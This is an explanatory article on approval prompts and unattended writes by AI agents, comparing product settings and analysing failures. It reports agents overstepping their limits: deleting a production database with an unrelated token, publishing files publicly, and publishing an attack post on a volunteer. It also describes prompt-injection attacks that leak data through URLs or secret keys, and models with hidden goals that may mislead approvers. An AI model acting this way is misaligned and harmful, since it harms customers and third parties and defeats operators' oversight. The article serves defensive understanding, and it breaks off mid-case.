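# Letting AI agents write to outside systems without asking: when to permit it, how to limit it and who decides

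## What does it mean for an agent to write to an outside system without asking?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. There is no consensus on a stricter definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes for organisations deploying agents. Some of an agent's actions only fetch information, while others change something, for example by editing a database, publishing code, sending a message or moving money.

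Many agent products show an approval prompt before a change of that kind, and the agent waits until a person accepts or rejects it. Many also have a setting that turns the prompt off. The agent then makes unattended writes, which are changes to systems outside its own workspace made without a person approving each one.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support, and a customer complains that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The agent reads her ticket, notes the complaint in her customer record, emails her an apology and refunds the $40. The shop is the agent's operator, the organisation that configures the agent and sets what it may do. The operator is separate from the company that trained the model and from the people who use the agent day to day. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same distinction between itself, the operators who build on its models and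 the end users.

### From the model's request to the refund

The language model can only request a refund. The shop's developers give it a list of tools, which might include one for refunds, along with each tool's name, description and inputs. When the model selects the refund tool, it outputs a tool call, which is structured text containing the tool's name and inputs, such as order 123 and $40. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own". No money moves until the software around the model runs the tool.

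That software compares the call with the shop's permission rules, which are stored instructions to allow, ask about or deny a class of tool calls. If the rule is "deny", the model receives a refusal. If it is "ask", the software shows the approval prompt. If it is "allow", the software executes the call without asking. It attaches a credential, typically a secret key or token that identifies the shop or one of its employees, and sends the refund request to the payment company. The payment company's servers check whether the credential permits refunds on that account and, if it does, make the change. The model then receives a confirmation, which it can use in its next call, perhaps to email the customer that her money is on its way.

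So the approval prompt comes after the model's request and before the software uses the credential. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has an example similar to the shop's, a "Support agent" with a tool for cancelling orders. In the November 2026 version, when the agent calls that tool, the run records an interruption instead of cancelling the order. The developer's application then approves or rejects the pending call and resumes the same run from its saved state. The payment company in the lamp example ordinarily couldn't tell an approved refund from an unapproved one, because both arrive with the same key.

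A pause for approval doesn't guarantee that a person reviews the call, either. OpenAI's sample code loops over the pending calls and approves every one. The loop is obviously a placeholder, but a product that kept it would approve every call without human review. Whether a call needs approval can also depend on its content. In a Python example from OpenAI, one function requires approval only if a subject line contains the word "refund", so an email with the subject "Your money back" wouldn't need it. One agent can therefore make attended and unattended writes within the same minute, so it makes more sense to ask which writes are unattended than whether the agent is.

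### Reads, writes and two meanings of "outside"

A write changes the state of a system or sends something to someone, while a read only retrieves information. Opening the ticket is a read, and the support agent's other three actions are writes. The email is a write because it sends a message to a customer, even though it makes no significant change to any database.

All three writes take effect outside the agent's workspace, the isolated area where it can keep drafts and run calculations without affecting anything else. The customer record is in the shop's own database, but the other two writes leave the organisation. The email goes to the customer's mail provider, and the refund goes through a payment company to a bank. The shop's staff can correct a wrong entry in their own database, but they cannot unsend an apology that names the wrong customer. IMDA makes a similar distinction between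 sandboxed tools, tools internal to the organisation and tools that reach external services. It also lists access to external systems as a risk factor that increases both the possible damage, because the agent can leak data to third parties or overload their systems, and the likelihood of damage, because material from outside may contain an attack.

An agent can leave data on an outside system even when it only means to read from it. HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic, classes some requests as "safe", including the ordinary request for a page. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, defines these requests as read-only in meaning because the sender asks for no change on the server. The server can still log what it receives, and that record can cause problems.

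An agent can send out private data just by loading a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), by Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell, describes an attack in which a malicious page induces a model to load an address with private data attached to the end. The attacker then reads the data in the server's logs. Suppose a stranger sends the shop a ticket with hidden text telling the agent to load a picture from an address that ends in another customer's phone number. (Planting instructions in content that an agent will read is called prompt injection.) The protocol defines this request as a read, but it sends the phone number to the stranger, so for the customer it is effectively a write.

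Spânu and Shadwell point out that a list of trusted sites doesn't fully solve this, because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. OpenAI instead lets its agents load an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already found that exact address in public. For any other address, the agent looks for a different site or the user sees a warning.

Whether an action is labeled a read or a write matters because approval rules often depend on the label. Microsoft's March 2026 documentation for an agent that diagnoses and repairs cloud services describes a "Review" mode in which the agent stops for consent before a write. Even in that mode, a read goes ahead at once if the agent has the necessary permission. Under any such rule, a web request that leaks data triggers no prompt if the software classes it as a read. Reads and writes are even harder to separate when an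 agent operates a whole computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent's one tool can do nearly anything a person could do at the machine, so a rule attached to the tool cannot distinguish looking at a refund form from submitting it.

### What the agent can do, and how much it decides alone

IMDA describes an agent along two dimensions. Its *action-space* is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and on the permissions attached to them. Its *autonomy* is the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how far people are involved. For that involvement IMDA gives four levels:

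| IMDA's level | When a person approves | The support agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Before every action | An employee clears each step, even opening the ticket |
| Agent and human collaborate | At significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the person can also pause the agent or take over at any time | The record update, the email and the refund each wait for an employee |
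| Agent operates, human approves | Only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount | The $40 refund goes through; a $400 refund waits |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never during the task, though an audit may follow | Everything goes through, and someone may read the log on Friday |

An agent that asks for approval before issuing a $400 refund but issues $40 refunds on its own is already making unattended writes. An operator can therefore permit some unattended writes while keeping a person in charge of the large ones.

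For these levels, IMDA cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In that paper, an "operator" is a user who directs the work personally and calls on the agent for help, not the organisation that configures the agent. An "observer" can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise change what the agent does.

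Feng and colleagues argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and the environment it works in. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but it may run all day without supervision. Another agent may have many tools and still return to its user for feedback before going on. The shop could use the same model to build a support agent that works unsupervised or one that stops for feedback.

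Turning off approval prompts gives an agent more autonomy but doesn't expand its access. In Microsoft's documentation, "run modes" control whether the agent asks before acting, permissions control whether it can reach a resource, and the agent needs both conditions satisfied. If an agent already has permission for a write, it asks for consent before using that permission in Review mode and uses it without asking in "Autonomous" mode. An agent that lacks the permission has to request temporary access from a user in either mode. *Run tools without user confirmation*, from Glean, a company that sells workplace search and agents, describes the same arrangement as of November 2026. Permissions and authentication stay in force whatever the setting, and a custom action still runs with the permissions of the user or process that started it.

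Removing the approval prompt can increase the risk even when the agent's permissions stay the same. Suppose the shop's payment key allows refunds of any size on any order. As long as an employee approves each refund, her judgement limits what the agent can refund, and the breadth of the key hardly matters. Without the prompt, the only limit is what the key allows. An operator therefore has good reason to check the agent's credentials before removing the prompt.

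Instructions are the other part of autonomy in IMDA's scheme. A support agent that must follow a fixed procedure (refund only damaged goods, only within 30 days) has less to decide than one told to keep customers happy, even if neither asks for approval. But an instruction in the model's prompt is a weaker limit than a restriction on the key, and IMDA advises organisations to prefer access controls that stop the agent from calling a tool at all.

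### When nobody is there to answer

An approval prompt takes a few seconds and some attention from an employee who is at the screen. It is a bigger problem for agents that start on a timer or in response to an event, such as a new ticket arriving at three in the morning. The June 2026 version of Glean's *Run actions without user confirmation* says the setting exists because the confirmation step blocks scheduled and background agents, which have no user present to approve their actions. At that time, the prompt still appeared whenever a user was present. By November, an agent's builder could also switch it off for individual steps in interactive sessions, so the user's absence is still the main reason for letting agents write without asking, but no longer the only one.

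Some products collect approval in advance for runs when no one will be present. In documentation available in 2026, Snowflake, a data-platform company, tells users to run a new automation once by hand and approve any permission prompts, so that future runs don't stall. The user gives that approval before the later actions exist. If the shop's employee approved the refund tool on Monday while reviewing the broken lamp case, Thursday's refund for a missing rug is still an unattended write, because she approved refunds as a kind of action but never saw this one.

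The software can also wait for approval. Cloudflare, which runs a platform for hosting applications, documents an approval step that can stay open for months or longer without keeping the agent running, and OpenAI's saved run state allows a similar delay. An operator can therefore keep the approval prompt even when nobody is in the office to answer it. Whether to accept the delay or let the agent write unattended depends on the task. A refund can probably wait until the office opens, but an agent meant to restart a failed server overnight is close to useless if it waits that long. A shop with thousands of tickets a day may never clear its queue of pending approvals.

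Even when the person is absent, the agent often acts under her identity. According to Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions*, scheduled agents run on the user's credentials, which expire every 14 days unless she refreshes them. In Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*, the November 2026 guidance for agents that individual users activate, access also depends on the identity of the user running the agent, regardless of who built it. The three-in-the-morning refund may then appear in the payment records under the name of an employee who was asleep. Under Glean's guidance, no one confirms each run, so people control the agent by deciding beforehand who may create and publish it, what it may take as input, and which tools it may use without confirmation.

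## How do products let an operator turn this on?

In Glean, two people must act before an agent can run a tool without asking. In the November 2026 version of the setting "Run without user confirmation", an administrator makes the tool eligible, and the person who builds the agent then switches off the confirmation prompt for a particular step.

Suppose the shop builds its support agent in Glean. In the admin console, the administrator sets "Run without user confirmation" to "Yes" for the refund tool. The agent still asks before each refund until its builder opens it, selects the step that issues the refund, ticks "Run without confirmation" and publishes the agent again. This removes the prompt from that step only, so the step that emails the customer works as before. The administrator's setting applies only to agents, so Glean's general chat assistant keeps its own confirmation rules.

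### What Glean changed between June and November 2026

In June, Glean gave administrators a single switch for each action pack, a bundle of related actions. By default, every write needed confirmation. If a pack could both comment on tickets and delete them, turning the switch on removed the prompt from both actions in background runs, unless the administrator had disabled deletion separately. To exempt only some actions, Glean told administrators to create a second copy of the pack with just those actions. The June instructions ended with the administrator clicking "Save" and included no box for the builder to tick, so, as described, one "Yes" covered every scheduled or background agent that used the pack.

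The November version gives finer control, since administrators can now set individual tools and builders have to opt in, but some of its defaults are more permissive. New custom actions start as "Yes", and every write tool on a newly connected MCP server starts as "Allowed", which is the equivalent setting. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.) Glean's other write tools keep their earlier defaults. An administrator who connects a server with thirty write tools therefore makes all thirty eligible without opening the setting. The new defaults also apply to tools that delete, close or archive things, which Glean advises administrators to turn off themselves.

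If no administrator ever set a value for an older custom action, it stays at "No" if Glean had already saved the old automatic "No", and otherwise it now inherits "Yes". Two actions that nobody made a decision about can therefore have opposite settings, so an administrator has to check each one.

The builder's box limits the harm from the new defaults because it starts unticked for newly added tool packs and MCP servers. Changing the administrator's defaults also never alters an existing step, so no agent started writing unattended when the defaults changed. But the new defaults did shift the decision from the administrator to the builder. In June, a write went ahead unattended only after an administrator had chosen to allow it. For a tool added in November, the administrator's permission is on by default, and only the builder has to make a choice. That is probably harmless in a company with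 two careful builders, but much less so where anyone in the sales department can publish an agent.

### How Claude Code's default moved to auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works in a developer's terminal or code editor. In Manual mode, it stops for the developer's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the developer's place, including writes to outside systems. As of November 2026, an agent in auto mode can normally push code to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one, without asking. It can also open a pull request (a proposal to merge code) if the pull request matches what the developer asked for.

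At first, developers had to turn on auto mode themselves, using a command-line flag described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. According to Anthropic's release notes for the first week of June (2026), customers who used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms still had to set an extra variable to opt in. Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026), dated 11 July, records that Anthropic had removed this requirement. Auto mode was then available on those platforms, but a session started in it only if someone had selected it.

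On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported the switch on the day it took effect. Auto mode stayed opt-in for Enterprise customers, developers paying through the API and the cloud platforms, to give administrators time to review it. Anthropic planned to change the default for these groups within about a month.

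Anthropic made auto mode the default for every plan and provider in version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, dates version 2.1.278 to 19 September, and on 4 November Anthropic (2026) mentioned version 2.1.288 in its changelog as an earlier release, so the change happened between those dates. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

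By November 2026, interactive sessions in the terminal and in Microsoft's VS Code editor started in auto mode by default on every plan, if the model supported it. But sessions started in Manual for organisations that used Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health records.

Runs without a user present are the other exception. A developer can start Claude Code from a script with the command `claude -p`, or build it into another program through Anthropic's Agent SDK. Both kinds of run start in Manual mode unless the developer selects another mode. In these Manual mode runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or software that approves it. The developer can also start the script in auto mode.

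This is nearly the reverse of Glean's arrangement. Glean introduced its setting for runs with no user present and kept the prompt for all other runs, while Claude Code drops most prompts when a developer is present and refuses unattended scripts. Both approaches are defensible, because a developer can see what the agent is doing and interrupt it, whereas a background agent in Glean is useless if it has to stop for approval at its first write.

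Before version 2.1.302, a scripted run could start in auto mode despite the exception for scripts if it didn't fetch feature flags, the remote settings Anthropic uses to turn features on and off. Anthropic's examples are runs on a third-party provider and runs with telemetry disabled. An engineer who turned off telemetry for privacy could therefore have changed what a nightly script was permitted to do, with no reason to expect that effect.

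### Seven products side by side

Most of the other products in the comparison are also coding agents. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside VS Code. Docker's *Permissions* covers a command-line agent that its author defines in a configuration file. Snowflake's *Permission modes* covers Cortex Code, also called CoCo, which works on a developer's files and the data in her Snowflake account. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* covers Agentforce Vibes, which is for people who write software on Salesforce. Agenta's *Control what an agent can do* sets out the permissions for a broader product, a platform for building agents that act through connected apps. The table is based on documentation available in November 2026.

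| Product | Who can change the setting | What one setting covers | Default | If nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | An administrator and the agent's builder, both of whom must agree | One step of one agent | The agent asks, but new custom actions and new MCP write tools are already eligible to skip the prompt | The prompt blocks the run; with both permissions in place, the write runs |
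| Anthropic's Claude Code | The user; an administrator can choose the starting mode or remove auto mode | A session, with starting modes for a machine, project or organisation | Auto mode in interactive sessions, Manual in scripted runs | A scripted run in Manual denies the call and continues |
| Codex in VS Code, as Microsoft describes it | The user; VS Code disables Codex where an organisation manages Copilot's settings | A session | "Default Permissions": Codex asks before using the internet or leaving the workspace | No stated rule for an unanswered prompt; under "Auto-Review", an automatic reviewer answers |
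| Docker's agent | The user; the agent's author can supply a default | A session, with rules for individual tools | Read-only tools run and everything else asks | "Restricted" mode denies, "autonomous" mode runs |
| Snowflake's Cortex Code | The user; an administrator can block "Bypass Approvals" | Every chat on the machine | "Default Approvals": new or risky calls ask | The run waits |
| Agenta | Whoever configures the agent | An agent, with exceptions for individual tools | "Allow all" | Under "Allow all", the call runs; if a rule requires approval, the run waits |
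| Salesforce's Agentforce Vibes | The user | A session, with exceptions for individual tools | Automatic approval of Salesforce MCP writes is off; Salesforce recommends a mode that asks before writes | No stated rule |

A setting with a modest name can cover very different actions in different products. When a user of Agentforce Vibes turns on automatic approval for Salesforce's MCP write tools, the agent still asks before it deploys or deletes anything, unless the user changes that for a specific tool. Glean's eligibility default has no such exclusion, so a tool that deletes customer records starts out just as eligible as one that adds a comment.

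### What happens when the prompt goes unanswered

The simplest approach is to pause a run that needs approval until someone responds. Agenta does this and displays "Waiting for your input". Snowflake recommends keeping its ordinary approvals even for overnight automations, reasoning that a stalled run is safer than a runaway agent with no approval prompts.

Docker's "restricted" mode, intended for unattended runs, allows calls that the software classes as safe, such as listing files, and denies everything else unless a rule allows it. On 6 November 2026 Anthropic added a similar setting for Claude Code's terminal sessions. When it is on, the software denies any call that would have waited on a prompt, and the agent continues with its turn.

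When the software denies a call, the agent continues with the rest of the job, which isn't always what the operator wants. Suppose the shop's agent can send emails without asking but needs approval for refunds. At three in the morning, when nobody is there to approve it, the software denies a $40 refund. The agent should then tell the customer that a person will look at her case, but it might instead send the email it had planned, promising her money that nobody has sent. When one write only makes sense if another has succeeded, stopping the whole run would be safer than denying a single call.

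According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a scripted Claude Code run used to end if auto mode blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. In Anthropic's November documentation, the same run continues without the blocked actions. An operator who relied on a failed run as a warning would no longer get one.

Some products also distinguish between a user who is slow to respond and one who is away. If an agent in auto mode tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, Claude Code's terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If nobody does, the software denies the deletion and gives the model instructions on what to do instead. After three of these prompts expire, it denies further attempts immediately, without a prompt, until the user sends a new message. This seems a good compromise for a rare and destructive action, because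 a user who is present can still decide, and the session doesn't hang if she is away.

The remaining option is to let the call run, as Cortex Code's "Bypass Approvals", Codex's "Full Access" and Docker's "autonomous" mode do for nearly everything. Snowflake, which makes Cortex Code, still excludes a few tools, including those that read the clipboard or run code in a live web page. Even with approvals bypassed, the agent must normally ask before creating an automation, because an automation keeps running after the chat ends. In Cortex Code's Auto mode, which was an opt-in preview, the agent can create an automation without asking if the automatic check finds that it matches the user's intent.

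### How much one switch grants

Suppose one of the shop's developers wants Cortex Code to rename a function across hundreds of files in a test copy of the website. To avoid clicking "yes" while it works, she switches to "Bypass Approvals", which Snowflake considers reasonable for repetitive, well-understood work as long as she switches back afterwards. She forgets to switch back, and the next day she opens a chat in a different project and asks for help with the customer database. The bypass is still on, because it applies to every chat in every project on her machine, so the agent can run, without asking, any database command that her account permits.

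The same lapse in Glean would affect one step of one agent. Narrow settings do require an operator with forty agents to make and track many small decisions, and a tired builder may tick every box. But a builder who ticks the wrong box has at least looked at the write she is exempting, while a machine-wide switch also covers writes its user hasn't thought of yet, including writes in future projects.

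Settings that cover a session fall in between, but they can outlast a single sitting. Docker's agent keeps its mode when a user resumes an old session, and any agents to which it delegates work inherit that mode. The approval prompt itself can also widen the permission. When Docker's agent asks about a single call, the user can press "A" to put the entire session into "autonomous" mode. Claude Code offers "Yes, and switch to auto mode" on many of its prompts for shell commands, and Cortex Code offers "Always allow", which permanently exempts that tool from approval on that machine, with a few exceptions. A user eager to dismiss a prompt about one write can therefore approve hundreds.

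### Permission that nobody decided to grant

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, writes that he had moved his own work to auto mode before June, knew what it did and accepted the blame if it went wrong. From 14 August it was the default, so it also applied to people who had never thought about it. Claude Code shows a notice the first time the default starts a session in auto mode. In the terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the session. A developer who misses it, and who is used to being asked before the agent publishes code, may only learn of the change when she sees the code in the repository.

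An operator can also turn this on without choosing it directly, through another setting or a default. In VS Code's Agents window, a user can have GitHub Copilot work in a separate worktree (a second working copy of the code), presumably to keep the agent's edits away from her own. Microsoft runs all worktree sessions at "Allow all", so she no longer gets approval prompts, including those for calls to outside services. In Agenta, new agents run every tool without asking unless the builder changes their permissions.

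A Docker agent's author can declare "autonomous" as the default in its configuration file. If a user downloads that file and hasn't set her own preference, the agent normally runs every call without asking her. Docker warns users to review such files first. Claude Code ignores the value "auto" in a project's own settings, but the terminal session then starts in the built-in default, even if the user has saved a different mode in her personal settings. That default is now auto mode for interactive sessions, so a downloaded repository with "auto" in its settings can still start her session in auto mode when she had chosen Manual.

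Anthropic's change still has some merit. The old default didn't ensure that anyone was making decisions either. By Anthropic's figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in the mode that skips nearly all checks, and a user who would otherwise have chosen that mode is better off with an automatic reviewer than with none. Anthropic also reports that auto mode matched or beat manual approval in its tests. Even if that is right on average, it doesn't help a shop whose policy requires an employee to approve every change to the website. After a software update, the shop's agents could begin pushing code without asking, even though the policy hadn't changed.

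An operator can protect itself fairly easily by saving "ask" as an explicit choice, even where "ask" is already the default, because in several of these products a new default applies only where no one has saved a setting. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), the August change kept defaults that users had set themselves unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and it didn't affect defaults managed by their organisation. Glean left stored values unchanged, and Docker ranks a user's own setting above the author's.

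But saving a default may not be enough for an organisation that wants the prompt to be compulsory. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes two controls. One sets the mode in which everyone's terminal sessions start, but employees can still switch to auto mode with a keystroke. The other removes auto mode altogether. Similarly, a managed default for Copilot in VS Code doesn't prevent a user from picking another level, so the organisation has to block the levels it doesn't want. Claude Code has a separate switch for the mode that skips nearly all checks, so if an administrator removes only auto mode, in which actions are reviewed, employees can still use a mode without that review.

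## What can go wrong when nobody approves the write?

Most writes an agent requests are harmless, even when nobody approves them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons a write might be harmful: the agent oversteps what its user authorised, it is mistaken about what a resource is or who owns it, someone else's instructions hijack it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic drew up the list for a coding agent, but an agent that answers customers could fail in the same ways.

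### Doing more than the user authorised

Overreach happens when an agent works towards the user's goal but does something the user never authorised. It often begins when the user names a result and leaves out most of the steps. The model fills them in with whatever seems likely to produce that result, and if a step fails, it tries another. Deleting a file that is in the way, or using a password from a nearby folder, can then look like ordinary problem-solving.

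In one entry in Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a code repository, and developers keep some on their own computers and others on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out a group by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on her own machine. Anthropic gives the vagueness of the request and the irreversibility of the deletion as reasons for blocking such a command.

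In another case from the log, an agent trying to share a script for debugging prepared a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a code-sharing site. Nobody had asked it to publish the script, which the user might have considered confidential. Anthropic describes a similar case in its August announcement. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automatic reviewer stopped it. In both cases the agent was only trying to make the file available to someone who needed to read it, but it chose a site where strangers could read it too.

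The shop's support agent could overreach without touching any code. Suppose an employee tells it to settle a complaint about a late rug, and the refund tool returns an error. The agent instead uses its gift card tool to send the customer a $200 card. She is delighted and the complaint is closed, but nobody at the shop had agreed to compensate people with gift cards.

Overreach is hard to catch because the agent shows no hostile intent. A reviewer can't judge the gift card from the tool call alone, since the shop does sometimes issue gift cards. He also has to know what the employee asked for and how much she meant to allow.

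### Acting on the wrong thing

An agent can also do what the user asked, but to the wrong object. In Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster of machines. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, guessed that the user meant the one with the closest matching name, and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else.

This happens because software identifies things by names and numbers, while people usually rely on context. The person who started a job knows what "my job" means, but the agent has to convert the phrase into an identifier, and the cluster will accept any valid identifier from an account with sufficient access. The same problem arises when an agent treats a shared database as a test copy, or a colleague's branch as its own. Anthropic describes these as mistakes about the "blast radius", meaning how much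 an action will affect.

An employee who is asked to approve the write may still miss such a mistake. If the shop has two customers named Maria Lopez, the agent might ask to refund $40 on order 132 when the broken lamp was order 123. The name and amount both look right to the employee. The prompt doesn't show which order the lamp was on, so she will approve the wrong refund unless she opens the ticket and compares the order numbers.

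### Following someone else's instructions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the shop's rules, the employee's request and a stranger's email as one long sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some of them more authority, but the model still interprets the whole sequence and can treat text it should only read as an instruction it should obey.

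An attacker can plant instructions where the agent is likely to find them, such as in a web page, a file or a support ticket. When the agent opens one of these as part of a legitimate task, the planted text enters the model's context. If the model follows the instructions, the resulting tool call looks like any other and uses the operator's credential, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password. Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation".

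To do this kind of damage, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted text, has access to something valuable and can act on the outside world. An AI support agent meets all three conditions if it reads messages from strangers, looks up customer records and sends emails. Once hijacked, it can draft an email containing another customer's phone number. If an employee has to approve each email, she has a chance to notice the recipient's unfamiliar address before it goes out, but without that step the email is sent before anyone can check it.

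In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, these attacks succeeded in zero to 19% of attempts, depending on the model and its safeguards. Injection differs from an agent's own errors because an attacker picks the action. An agent might mistakenly refund the wrong order, which will usually be a small one. An attacker will ask for the largest refund he thinks he can get, and if it works, he can send the same ticket again or try it on every other shop that uses the same product.

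### Pursuing a goal of its own

Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, but the model might acquire an unintended goal that leads to the same behaviour during training. Researchers call such a model misaligned. It could help its user for as long as helping served its own goal, then act against the user when helping no longer did.

Anthropic wrote that it didn't currently see misalignment as a cause in practice, although it checks every model for it before release. It tuned its automatic reviewer to catch overreach and honest mistakes instead, because its internal testing had produced real examples of both. That is a reasonable priority, but misalignment would be harder for an operator to fix. Clearer instructions should reduce overreach, and clearer names should reduce mistakes about ownership. Neither would do much about a model that didn't share the user's aims, and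 such a model might also describe its action misleadingly when it asked for approval.

A request to delete a customer database can look the same from the outside whether the agent was overeager, confused, hijacked or hostile, and Anthropic's defence is to block it in every case. The cause matters more afterwards, when the operator has to decide whether to rewrite the instructions, rename the databases, keep strangers' text away from the agent or stop using the model.

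### Why outside writes do more damage

When Claude Code edits a file inside a developer's project, the developer can compare the new version with the old one and restore the old one. Auto mode therefore lets such edits through without review. Outside systems seldom offer as good a way to check and undo a change.

A message is the simplest example of a write that can't be fully undone. If the support agent emails a customer's address and phone number to someone else, the shop can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the email, but it can't make her forget what she read. A public post is worse because the shop doesn't know who has read or copied it. Secret keys are a partial exception, since the owner can cancel a leaked key and issue a new one, but only after finding out that it leaked. In one entry in Anthropic's log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing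 cluster. That upload didn't send the token outside the company, but it presumably put it within reach of people who weren't meant to have it.

An outside write can also lead other people to act. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change is harder to reverse when it creates obligations, such as a contract or a sale. If the shop's purchasing agent orders 400 lamps instead of 40, the supplier may pack them, book a lorry and turn away another buyer. The shop can correct its own database in a minute, but it may still have to pay for the lamps, depending on the contract and the law. Even if it owes nothing, it may have to argue with the supplier first.

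The people harmed by an agent's write often had no say in the decision to skip approval. The operator gets faster service by turning off the approval prompt, but a customer whose phone number leaks never saw that setting. An operator that looks only at its own losses will therefore underestimate the risk. It will notice the refunds it paid by mistake, but may never hear about the stranger who received a threatening email from its agent and blocked the address.

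Agents also repeat their errors quickly. An employee who misreads the refund policy might issue five bad refunds before a colleague corrects her, but an agent can make the same mistake on every ticket that arrives overnight. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for oversight to stop unauthorised actions before they cause harm. It also warns that one error can lead to others, as when an invented stock figure causes later steps to order far too much. In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a cluster runs software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

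The length of a run matters as well as its speed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that a model that works for longer has more chances to do something its user doesn't want. During limited internal use of such a model, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, and it paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests, adding monitoring that follows a whole run and giving users more visibility and control. An operator that has tested its agent on ten-minute tasks should be cautious about leaving it to run all weekend.

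### Two deleted databases

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the account of its founder, Crane, who was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

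Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It deleted the volume, which held live customer data, using an access token from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volume deletions. Crane said the whole thing took nine seconds.

Several safeguards might have stopped it. The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked, but they were only written instructions to the model, and nothing enforced them. Railway's API, which lets other software send it commands, executed the deletion without asking for confirmation. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask him before the agent ran a command.

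When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. He treats this reply as a confession. It is weak evidence, because a model asked to explain its action will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. But the explanation does fit the other facts. If it is right, the agent overreached, both by deleting a volume and by using a token that PocketOS had created for another purpose, and it was honestly mistaken about which data the volume held.

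Crane wrote his account before anyone knew whether the data would come back. He had restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. It came too late for the drivers who had arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars from firms with no record of their reservations.

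Crane and Railway disagree about some technical facts. Crane writes that every Railway token had complete access, while Abdelwahab lists narrower types but says the broadest was the easiest to create. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed the backups stored with the volume. Abdelwahab says it made backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Both men have an interest in where the blame falls, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Abdelwahab was defending his employer's product. They agree on the central point that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. Abdelwahab adds that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, and that Railway has since extended this delay to the API.

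The programmer Alexey Grigorev lost a database in a similar way. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he wanted to move the website of one project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud. An AI agent ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure, and deleted the systems behind a different project, the DataTalks.Club course platform. These included the platform's network, its services and a database with years of course data.

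The agent was supposed to be cleaning up duplicates. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell what was real from what was safe to delete. Amazon's support staff helped Grigorev get his data back, and he later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes end to end. He had authorised the agent to change his cloud infrastructure, so the deletion looks much more like a mistake than overreach, and he was partly responsible for it. An approval prompt would have helped only if he had looked closely enough to see that the command applied to the wrong site.

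### A published attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents. According to Willison (2026), the agent had submitted code for a minor improvement, and after Shambaugh closed the submission, it replied with a link to the post.

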